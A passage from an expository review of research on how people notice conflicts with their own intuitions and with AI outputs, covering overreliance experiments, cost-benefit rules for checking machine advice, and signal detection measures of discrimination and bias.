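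People can therefore go wrong because they never noticed a conflict, or because they noticed it and then argued themselves back into their first answer. To tell these apart, Pennycook and colleagues gave 62 students a fast version of the problem that replaced the description with a single trait. For example, a person might be "kind" and come from a group of mostly politicians and a few nannies. When the trait and the numbers pointed to the same answer, students took 0.70 seconds on average. When the two clashed, they took 1.10 seconds if they chose the stereotyped answer and 1.26 if they followed the numbers. So they usually slowed down even when they gave the stereotyped answer.

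Ten of the 58 students with usable data (17%) did not slow down on the clashing problems when they gave the stereotyped answer. They chose the answer that fit the numbers only 5.8% of the time, about as often as they made plain mistakes on problems with no clash. The other students chose it 48.7% of the time. These ten seem to have missed the conflict altogether.

The students' times alone can't settle this, because a student who strongly favours stereotypes would give stereotyped answers faster anyway. A second experiment partly addressed this problem by randomly assigning 60 students to extreme numbers or to milder ones, such as 700 to 300. With the milder numbers, the delay before a stereotyped answer fell from about 0.60 seconds to 0.12, while the delay before an answer based on the numbers hardly changed (0.72 and 0.69 seconds). This is good evidence that noticing a conflict and setting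 aside a first answer are separate steps, and that people miss weak conflicts more easily.

### The feeling of rightness

The psychologist Valerie Thompson has a related explanation based on how the first answer feels. As Ackerman and Thompson (2017) describe it, a Type 1 process produces an answer along with a *feeling of rightness* about it. The person tends to leave the answer alone if this feeling is strong and is more likely to think again if it is weak. Ackerman and Thompson distinguish this feeling from final confidence, which is how likely the person thinks their final answer is to be correct.

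Thompson traces the feeling that an answer is right to fluency, meaning how easily the answer came to mind. Fluency is a poor guide to how hard a question is. In the bat-and-ball problem, the wrong answer, $0.10, comes to mind easily and so feels right. Thompson's account is about answers that people produce themselves. A smoothly worded answer from a chatbot might create a similar feeling, but separate experiments would need to test that.

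To measure the feeling, researchers need to record the first answer before the person reconsiders it. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook introduced the *two-response method* for this in 2011. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind and rate how right it feels. They then see the same problem again, with as much time as they like, and give a final answer. Later researchers added a strict deadline for the first answer and a memory task to occupy working memory, so that participants could hardly deliberate.

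The method also showed that some people give the correct answer straight away, even under the deadline and while holding other information in memory. The older account, in which people make a hasty error and then carefully correct it, had left this out.

Wim De Neys and his colleagues have collected much of the evidence that people sense conflicts they don't act on. In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013), De Neys, Rossi and Houdé compared the bat-and-ball problem with a control version about a magazine and a banana, which has no tempting wrong answer. PsyPost's *We know when we're being lazy thinkers* reports that 21% of participants solved the bat-and-ball problem and 98% solved the control. People who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control. They apparently sensed that something was off, but lower confidence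 doesn't mean they knew what was wrong, and they might simply have found the wording harder.

Brain scans and experiments with deadlines add to this evidence. Pennycook and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which De Neys and others scanned people's brains while they solved problems like the one about Paul. When numbers and stereotype clashed, the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with detecting conflict, was more active even when people gave the stereotyped answer. A region associated with holding back a response was more active only when they chose the numbers. In other experiments, numbers and stereotypes interfered with each other even when people had little time to answer, so people seem to register both without deliberating. Not everyone does this on every task. In one study of a different kind of probability problem, 44% of participants showed no drop in confidence when they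 gave the tempting wrong answer.

Nobody has fully combined the account based on the feeling of rightness with the one based on noticing conflict. Pennycook and colleagues left the feeling of rightness out of their model because their data did not address it. Noticing a conflict may prompt people to think partly by weakening this feeling, as De Neys's confidence results suggest.

### When the second answer comes from a machine

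In these puzzles, people think of both conflicting answers themselves, whereas an automated output can supply one of them. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) apply the three-stage model this way in *Thinking Twice*, treating AI assistance as an external source of conflict.

A disagreement with a machine should be easier to notice than one between two half-formed thoughts, because the machine's answer is written down. But the person needs a view of their own for the output to contradict. A nurse who has just seen a patient and thought "she looks fine" will notice the conflict when the software shows a sepsis alert. If the nurse reads the alert before seeing the patient, there is no earlier impression to compare it with, and the alert may become the first answer. Some designs therefore ask for the person's own answer before showing the output.

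After noticing the conflict, the nurse may decouple, which means going through the readings as if either verdict could be right. Or she may rationalise, in favour of either her own impression ("It always goes off after surgery") or the machine's output ("It must have picked up something I missed").

The danger arises when an automated output agrees with a person's mistake. Suppose a person thinks the ball costs 0.10 and asks a chatbot, which also answers 0.10. Both are wrong, but the agreement makes the person more certain. Someone who had doubts and asked the chatbot to check would end up worse off than someone who kept their doubts.

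The size of this danger depends on whether the person and the machine make the same mistakes. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the person is right with probability *h* and that the machine is right with probability *m*. If their mistakes are independent, the share of agreements in which both are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-h)(1-m)}{hm + (1-h)(1-m)}$$

In an experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people working alone were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right on 11 of 15 cases, or 73%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong in about 16% of the cases where they agreed, compared with 27% of all cases for the AI alone. Agreement would then be evidence that the answer was right, and a person would have good reason to move on quickly.

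If the machine had the same accuracy but erred only on cases that the person also got wrong, the two would agree about 92% of the time, and 29% of those agreements would be wrong. The machine would be right every time they disagreed, so a person who stopped to think only when they disagreed would never catch a machine error. Shaw and Nave's puzzles came closer to this situation than to the one with independent errors, because their chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people.

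### Fifteen students who might drop out

Spillner and colleagues had planned to compare different ways of explaining an AI's suggestions. But their participants often gave the explanations little attention, so the researchers analysed this lack of attention instead.

Each participant predicted whether 15 real Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. A table gave each student's grades, credits, family background, and tuition and debt. Participants made their own choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Nobody told them whether they had been right. The analysis covers 283 people. For 72 of them, the AI gave no explanation. The others saw which facts had counted for and against the prediction, shown as coloured highlighting in the table (74 people), a bar chart (63) or a written text (74).

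Agreement with the AI sped people up more than anything else about the case. When the AI's suggestion matched their own choice, they took 0.544 times as long over the final decision as when it didn't (95% confidence interval 0.477 to 0.622). Spillner and colleagues estimated this by modelling the logarithm of time, holding constant the type of explanation and the time spent on the first choice. The three-stage model predicts this effect if a visible disagreement counts as a conflict. People also took longer over the AI's suggestion when they had taken longer over their own choice, perhaps because they were less sure of that choice.

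In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In the second round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the clearly incorrect option. Of those who saw it and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. All of them had already made the same choice as the AI, on the easiest case in the set. So this result mostly shows that people don't read an explanation closely when it supports what they already think. A few may have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

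It would be natural to expect the people who hurried to do worse. They didn't.

| Time taken over the choice | First choice correct | Final choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

The final decisions that took longest were the least accurate. People don't spend equal time on easy and hard cases, so these raw figures don't show that thinking longer made people less accurate.

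When the AI disagreed with people in the study, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They were therefore correct in 48% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 66% of those where it was wrong. Their accuracy across all disagreements must have been between those two figures, whatever the mix of right and wrong AI answers. Since their overall accuracy was 72.3%, their accuracy on agreements must have been higher than that. People spent about half as long on agreements, so their quick decisions included more of the cases they had already got right.

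Case difficulty could even hide a real benefit of taking longer. In a hypothetical study, extra time raises accuracy from 85% to 88% on easy cases and from 55% to 60% on hard ones. If easy cases make up 80% of the quick decisions but only 30% of the slow ones, quick decisions will be right 79% of the time and slow ones 68%. To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to set how long people take, or compare quick and slow decisions about the same case.

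The explanations slowed people down. Compared with no explanation, highlighting nearly doubled the time they took, the bar chart tripled it and the text quadrupled it, though text also takes longer to read. People who saw text or a chart were also more willing to switch to the AI's answer. But among participants with no experience of AI who saw text, 77% switched when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad despite the extra reading. People who had taken longer over their own choice were less likely to give it up, either because they had better reasons for it or because they had become attached to it.

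### Sixty thousand small revisions

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how far people changed their estimates after advice, whereas Spillner and colleagues could see only whether people switched. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI assistant that was right about 76% of the time then labelled each face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

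In 78.6% of the pairs, the estimate didn't change. When people were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their estimates moved by less than one percentage point on average. When they had put the chance at 10% or less and the AI's verdict was "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Estimates that started just below 50% moved by only about 8 points.

The biggest conflicts therefore produced the biggest revisions. This is hard to square with the feeling of rightness, which might have led the surest people to revise least. But their judgements also had the most room to change, and on average they still thought afterwards that the person was probably under 21. The differences between participants fit Thompson's account better, because people who reported more confidence in their own judgement gave the AI less weight.

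Longer pauses after the advice went with more frequent and larger revisions, but the time people took before the advice did not by itself predict whether they would revise. Kovach and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, since deciding to move a slider, and how far, itself takes time. When the advice confirmed an extreme belief and people changed nothing, they still spent a median of two seconds, which Kovach and colleagues take as a sign that they gave the decision some time. Two seconds is not much, though, when it includes reading a pop-up message, closing it and submitting the figure again.

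### Where people look

Eye-tracking can show whether people went back to the evidence, which timing them can't. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) fitted 56 medical students and doctors with eye-tracking glasses. Each participant judged 24 chest X-rays for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with an AI recommendation beside the image. The recommendation was wrong for six X-rays. Half the participants could also open a card describing where on the X-ray to look and what to look for, but giving no further verdict.

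When the recommendation was wrong, participants looked back and forth between it and the X-ray more often and spent longer looking at the X-ray. The card strengthened both tendencies. On the six wrong recommendations, people without the card switched their gaze 6.0 times per X-ray and spent 4.3 seconds on the image, while those with it switched 8.5 times and spent 5.1 seconds. This behaviour is consistent with people sensing a conflict between the image and the advice and going back to check.

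The wrong recommendations always came with the same six X-rays, so another possible reading is that these images were harder to interpret. Han and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but only with a rough index of their own. The looking had a modest effect on the outcome. Participants rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations with the card and 51.2% without it, a difference that Han and colleagues don't treat as evidence of better diagnosis.

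An explanation can also lead people to look less at the evidence. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tracked the gaze of 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, as they accepted or declined an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. When each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", the median share of looking time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. People accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without reasons.

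Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons may have reduced the need to check the plan by eye. They may be right, but the reasons also added text to the part of the screen that staff looked at more. The results probably differ from those of the X-ray study because people in that study were given a card on what to inspect, while staff in this one were given reasons why the advice was good. Staff who felt more confident in their decisions accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions, which fits the feeling of rightness.

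Looking back and forth between options can also be a sign of doubt. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports that people choosing the better of two AI-generated images switched between them more often when they had little confidence in their choice. The rate of switching predicted confidence with 66% accuracy, which is useful over many choices but too unreliable to show whether someone doubted a particular one.

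Measurements of time and gaze are most useful for ruling things out. A person who decides in two seconds has not read a long explanation, and a doctor who never looks at the X-ray has not compared it with the AI's verdict. But a doctor who looks at the X-ray for ten seconds might be testing the verdict, looking for anything that supports it, or thinking about something else. Pennycook and colleagues give an example from a well-known logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. People spend much of their time looking at the cards they end up choosing, which suggests that they are finding reasons for a choice they have already made.

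A delay alone also can't show which kind of deliberation took place. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, students slowed down on the clashing problems whether they kept the stereotyped answer or dropped it. Recording people's answers before and after they see the output shows who changed their mind, but it can't separate people who tested their first answer and found it sound from people who only looked for reasons to keep it.

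## When reflection is worth its cost

Going back over a machine's output takes time and attention, and a person who does so may end up throwing out an answer that was right. Whether it is worth doing depends on what it costs and what it is likely to gain. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this reasoning to thinking in general. They treat human cognition as the best use of limited mental resources, so a rough rule of thumb can be the sensible choice even when a slower method would be more accurate. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) expresses the idea as a formula:

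$$\text{value of a way of thinking} = \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]$$

Whether reflection is worthwhile depends on how good the result is likely to be for the person, on average, and on what the same time and mental resources could have achieved elsewhere. By this standard, a nurse who accepts an alert without reflecting may be using her attention well if another patient needs it more.

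### A rule for when to check

Suppose a person can accept an output or check it first. Let *q* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that checking corrects a wrong output, and *f* the chance that checking spoils a right one. Let *L* be the loss from an error and *c* the cost of checking. Checking saves *L* when it corrects an error and loses *L* when it creates one, so it pays when

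$$q\,d\,L - (1-q)\,f\,L > c$$

In an invented example, checking corrects 60% of wrong outputs and introduces errors into 5% of right ones, and an error causes a loss of 100.

| Chance the output is wrong (*q*) | Saved by correcting errors | Lost by spoiling right outputs | Net gain before the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30.0 | 2.5 | +27.5 |
| 0.10 | 6.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 4.9 | −3.7 |

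Leaving effort aside, checking outputs helps on average only when the share that are wrong, *q*, is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the average gain from checking a wrong output and *f* is the average loss from checking a correct one. Here that threshold is about 0.077. If one output in ten is wrong, checking is worthwhile only if the effort of each check is valued at less than 1.5, in the same units as *d* and *f*. If one in fifty is wrong, checking does harm on average even if it takes no effort.

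When a machine is more accurate, a person checking its outputs has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. If *q* is 0.02, a person who checks 1,000 outputs corrects 12 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 49 of the 980 right ones, so about four out of five overrides are mistakes. Someone who knew this could keep checking but override an output only when the evidence against it was very strong. Checking would then waste time but do little damage. The harm comes from acting on ordinary doubts about a machine that is seldom wrong. In practice, *d* probably also falls as the machine improves, because its remaining errors may be the hard ones.

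High stakes don't always justify a second look, because *L*, the loss from an error, multiplies both the expected benefit and the expected harm of checking. If *q* is 0.02 and *L* is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss from checking rises from 3.7 to 37. High stakes are a reason to find a better check, such as a blood test. At the same *q* and the original stakes, a check that spoils only 1% of right outputs gives a small expected net gain of 0.22.

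The rule also depends on both kinds of error being equally harmful, and on a hospital ward they aren't. Suppose that half of all sepsis alerts are false, a needless call to the doctor does 10 units of harm, and a missed case does 1,000. If checking an alert first catches 60% of false alerts but wrongly dismisses 5% of real ones, it prevents an average of 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 units of harm per alert and causes 0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 25. The nurse would therefore do less harm by calling the doctor about every alert, even though half are false.

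### Why people seldom know how often the machine is wrong

To use the rule, a person needs to know *q* for the particular output they are judging, and the system's average can be a poor substitute. On the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used in 2026, *q* was close to 1 for the model in their experiments. It was much lower for three leading chatbots, except on one obscure question (what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*), which all three got wrong.

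Error rates also vary widely within one system. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI fact-checker built at Google DeepMind and tested on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among the runs as its confidence. Overall it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. By subtraction, the AI was right on about 92% of the remaining sentences, and the human majority on about 82%. Replacing the AI's verdict with the human majority's would therefore have raised accuracy by 11 points on the low-confidence sentences and lowered it by 10 on the rest.

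Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no such confidence figure, and they learn slowly from experience. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this difficulty. Simulated users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. Only verifying gives them accurate information about the AI, while accepting without verifying leaves them with a noisier, more favorable impression. These modeling assumptions seem realistic because an unchecked wrong answer often looks just like a right one.

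Even people who check outputs may need to check many of them to find an error. If one output in ten is wrong, a person who checks 20 outputs perfectly still has a 12% chance of finding no errors (0.9²⁰). If the checks catch only 60% of errors, the chance is 29%. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes another possible problem, a *fallacy of composition*, in which people see an AI do well on a narrow task and infer that it is competent at others that need different, untested abilities.

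### Making checks cheaper

If people weigh effort in roughly this way, they should check more when checking is easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In most earlier experiments, explaining an AI's suggestion had left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations had been about as much work as doing the task.

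Across five studies, 731 people tried to identify which of a maze's four exits was the correct one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's choice of exit. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. These participants could check the answer by following the route instead of solving the maze.

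In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50, which are slow to solve alone, it reduced this overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked less well than highlighting, and apparently no better than no explanation. In an exploratory test, the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong answer.

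In the fourth study, 114 people earned one cent for each correct answer in a hard maze during one half of the session and 50 cents during the other. They overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was larger. In the fifth, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits while seeing only the AI's exit and earning fewer credits while seeing its route as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more when the route was highlighted than when it was given as written directions.

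Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice. The bonus study is their strongest evidence, since the mazes were no easier with a 50-cent bonus. The effect of maze size is harder to interpret, because someone who tries to solve a huge maze and fails may also accept the AI's exit. A highlighted route both lowers *c* and raises *d*, and the studies don't separate the two effects. Few explanations outside a laboratory show a mistake as clearly as a line drawn through a wall.

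Later work suggests that an explanation can make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers with a source document, and some groups also received extra help. Explanations written by a language model made them trust and accept the answers more and detect errors less well. A tool that offered supporting information without recommending a decision made them accept fewer answers, with some tendency to reject too many. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes sources, which make an answer easier to check, from explanations, which may only make it feel complete.

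Jain and colleagues found the same difference when they showed human raters their fact-checker's output for the sentences on which its confidence was lowest. When its verdict was right, raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower raters' accuracy. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. The values of *d* and *f* therefore depend on the person as well as the display.

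Outside the laboratory, checking an automated output may take a few seconds or be impossible. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that a chatbot user can quickly look something up, whereas someone using a decision-support system often has no independent way to verify its output before deciding. Even looking something up can be difficult. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists unreliable internet connections, costly mobile data, paywalled journals and a lack of local reference sources as obstacles to checking in poorer regions.

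People don't always check automated outputs, even when checking is easy. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had web search available alongside a chatbot and still relied on the chatbot. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes toward chatbots, and much less on the answer. Some checked whatever the context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. This counts against the idea that people decide case by case whether to check. However, deciding case by case also takes effort, and a fixed habit might work reasonably well for someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones at a glance.

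### Deadlines, money and feedback

Under a deadline, checking uses up scarce time and is less likely to succeed. Shaw and Nave tested this in their second experiment, with 485 people. It used the same kind of puzzles as their first, with a chatbot that gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. They gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned $0.20 and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got neither the rewards nor the feedback. In both experiments, everyone also had one puzzle without the chatbot, placed at random among the others.

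| | No time limit | 30 seconds | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct with chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Followed right answers, if asked | 80.3% | 67.4% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overrode wrong answers, if asked | 25.4% | 27.7% | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Shaw and Nave had expected the time limit to make people rely on the chatbot more, but people under pressure opened it about as often as the others (49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9%) and overrode its wrong answers about as often. They were less likely, however, to replace a wrong answer with the right one. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they didn't follow it but still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8% of cases, and got it right in only 6.2%. Puzzles that people didn't finish counted as wrong, which may account for some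 of this. Correcting a bad output requires finding the right answer as well as rejecting the wrong one, and that also takes time.

The time limit also changed how useful it was to consult the chatbot. Shaw and Nave compared the 315 people who opened the chatbot at least twice with the 170 who opened it once or never. Averaged over puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong, the frequent users got about 50% correct without a time limit and 42% with one, while the others got 51.5% without a limit and 34.0% with one. Consulting a chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore did frequent users little harm without a time limit, and may have helped them with one. The two groups did about equally well on a short intelligence test, but people chose how often to consult the chatbot, so the groups could have differed in other ways.

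In the third experiment, people who received both pay and feedback overrode the chatbot's wrong answers more than twice as often. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart. The largest improvement, 22 points, came on the puzzle without the chatbot. Much of the effect probably came from people working harder or learning to distrust their own first answers. The chatbot added about 7 points to accuracy for people who had neither pay nor feedback, and nothing for people who had both.

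The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, because the same people got both. In the rule, payment raises *L*, while feedback gives people information about *q*. Other experiments suggest that either could have contributed. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied only the bonus and gave no feedback while it applied, and Marcoccia and colleagues also found that money alone made people ask the AI less often. Jones and colleagues gave feedback without changing the pay, and their students became much less willing to follow an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row.

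Money can also reward the wrong thing. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a rule like the one above, for the case where checking means solving the problem oneself. If *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> are the chances that the AI and the human are right, γ is the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

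$$P_{AI} \ge P_{H} - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose a person earns six pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would give up half a penny to avoid the effort of working out the answer themselves. They should then accept answers from an AI that is up to 8 percentage points less accurate than they are. This is a sensible response to the pay, although an employer might call it overreliance.

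Holstein and colleagues tried to reduce people's reliance on an AI's answers by paying them extra to solve problems themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. One group earned six pence for each correct answer. A second earned three pence for each correct answer, plus three more if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned three pence, plus six more if they had solved the image themselves when the AI was unsure. People accepted the AI's answer outright on 50.5% of images in the first group, 13.0% in the second and 19.9% in the third.

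Accuracy differed little between the groups, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be well within chance with 60 people per group. Many people, especially in the second group, chose to solve the image themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus looked more useful on images where people usually beat the AI, where accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% under ordinary pay. But people offered this bonus worked more slowly. Multiplying the average number of images they finished by their accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay.

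### Is it rational to follow a machine that is usually right?

When a machine is usually right and checking it is hard, following it without checking may not be a failure of judgement, because a person who does so will make some mistakes but fewer than by any other practical method. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". People also sometimes fail to follow correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams answered questions alongside AI. The teams failed to adopt correct advice on 3.9% of the occasions when it could have helped them, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right.

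The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments gave wrong answers about half the time, which is the usual argument for checking them. At that rate even a mediocre check can be worth making, but the participants didn't know the rate and, without feedback, had little chance to find out. Someone who always followed the chatbot would also have got about 50% of the puzzles right, slightly more than people managed alone without pay or feedback.

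The people who received pay and feedback are a better test because they had a reason to care and could see the errors. They got 64% right without the chatbot, so following it blindly would have lowered their score by about 14 points. They followed 58% of the wrong answers they saw, but also nearly all the right ones. Frequent users of the chatbot got about 63% of their puzzles right, compared with about 65% for people who rarely or never opened it. If using the chatbot saved effort, the slightly lower accuracy may have been worth it.

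Their confidence is harder to defend. Across both groups in the third experiment, people rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 on puzzles where they had access to the chatbot, but got about 56% of them right. Their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. A person who had correctly judged the chatbot to be unreliable, and followed it only to save effort, wouldn't have been so sure. However, people were also far too confident without the chatbot, at 78 out of 100 with about 53% correct, so the chatbot doesn't explain most of the overconfidence.

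These experiments test a habit in conditions where the assumption behind it is false. They can show how strong the habit is, but not whether it serves people well with the machines they normally use. To test that, researchers would need to give groups machines of different accuracy, let each group learn how accurate its machine was, and see whether the groups with more accurate machines checked them less. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI's advice is usually correct.

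## What reflection achieves, and for whom

A person who reflects on an automated output may correct an error, but they may also just justify an answer they would have given anyway, or reject an output that was correct. Suppose ward software gives a sepsis alert for a patient who looks fine to the nurse, and she spends three minutes on the chart. If the alert is false, she may discover the error. She may also pick out only the readings that fit her impression that the patient is fine. If the alert is real and she dismisses it because the patient's temperature is normal, the patient would have been better off had she called the doctor at once.

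Self-justification, the "rationalisation" of the three-stage model, is hard to observe, because the decision stays the same and only the person's confidence may change.

Indirect evidence suggests that people hold on to their own answers too firmly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Yet when a second person judged such cases without seeing the AI's answer, that person agreed with the AI 71% of the time, so people doing the same task could evidently often find the right answer on their own. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because everyone in the first group had just got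 the case wrong, and some of them may have known less.

### Better judgement or just more rejection

If people override more wrong outputs after reflecting, they may have become better at recognising errors, or they may just be rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two changes. Let *H* be the share of right outputs that a person follows and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

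$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The first number, *d*′, measures discrimination. It is zero if the person follows right and wrong outputs equally often. The second, *c*, measures *response bias*, and is negative for someone who leans towards accepting outputs and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting them.

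Two hypothetical reviewers, Anna and Ben, have the same 100 yes-or-no outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. They would make the same decisions if they worked quickly. Their manager then asks them both to take more care.

| | Either reviewer, working quickly | Anna, taking care | Ben, taking care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 80) | 72 | 55 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
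| Correct decisions | 80 | 69 | 86 |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.81 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.77 | 0.02 | −0.38 |

Both reviewers halve their overreliance, so counting only the wrong outputs they followed would show equal improvement. Ben has found something that distinguishes the errors, but Anna is no better than before at telling right outputs from wrong ones. She wants more evidence before accepting any output, so she rejects 17 more right outputs while catching six more errors. Her response bias is now almost exactly neutral, which doesn't suit a system that is right four times out of five.

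The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets had both of Anna's problems. When they disagreed with the AI, they followed 34% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, but people ended up with the right answer in about 52%. In the four datasets where the AI explained its answers, the explanations had no consistent effect on *d*′ or *c*.

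In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, by contrast, people improved in the way Ben did. Among those who consulted the chatbot, *d*′ was about 0.3 with neither pay nor feedback and about 1.2 with both. The bias towards accepting the chatbot's answers was only slightly weaker with both, at −0.8 compared with −1.0. Reflection may have produced the gain in *d*′, but the feedback also showed people which kinds of answer were wrong.

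Measuring only overall accuracy can miss a change in bias. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people reached similar accuracy with different designs of AI support, but required less evidence when the design centred on a recommendation. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this shift.

### Overriding a good machine to look competent

People also override correct outputs for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested whether people do this because they care how they look to someone else, even when they gain nothing from looking good.

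In the experiment, 220 Americans sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image they chose a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. The instructions accurately gave the AI's success rate as 85%. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly drawn image was right, so they had no financial reason to avoid the AI. Everyone then had to join a short video call to find out whether they had won. Almog told a random half that the call would also cover how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with the average participant.

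| | Ordinary call | Call that reviewed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer right | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| Seconds spent on the AI's recommendation | 6.7 | 6.1 |

The differences in switching and final accuracy were statistically significant, and the other two were not. Both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

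People who expected a review switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often and were 2.7 points less accurate, so each extra override lost them 0.6 of a correct answer on average. Almog estimates that they rejected recommendations that were 85% accurate in favor of their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. The 25% may be too high, because the AI must have been less accurate on images where it disagreed with the person. If nearly all the agreements were right, the AI was about 73% accurate on those images, which would put people's own answers at around 13%.

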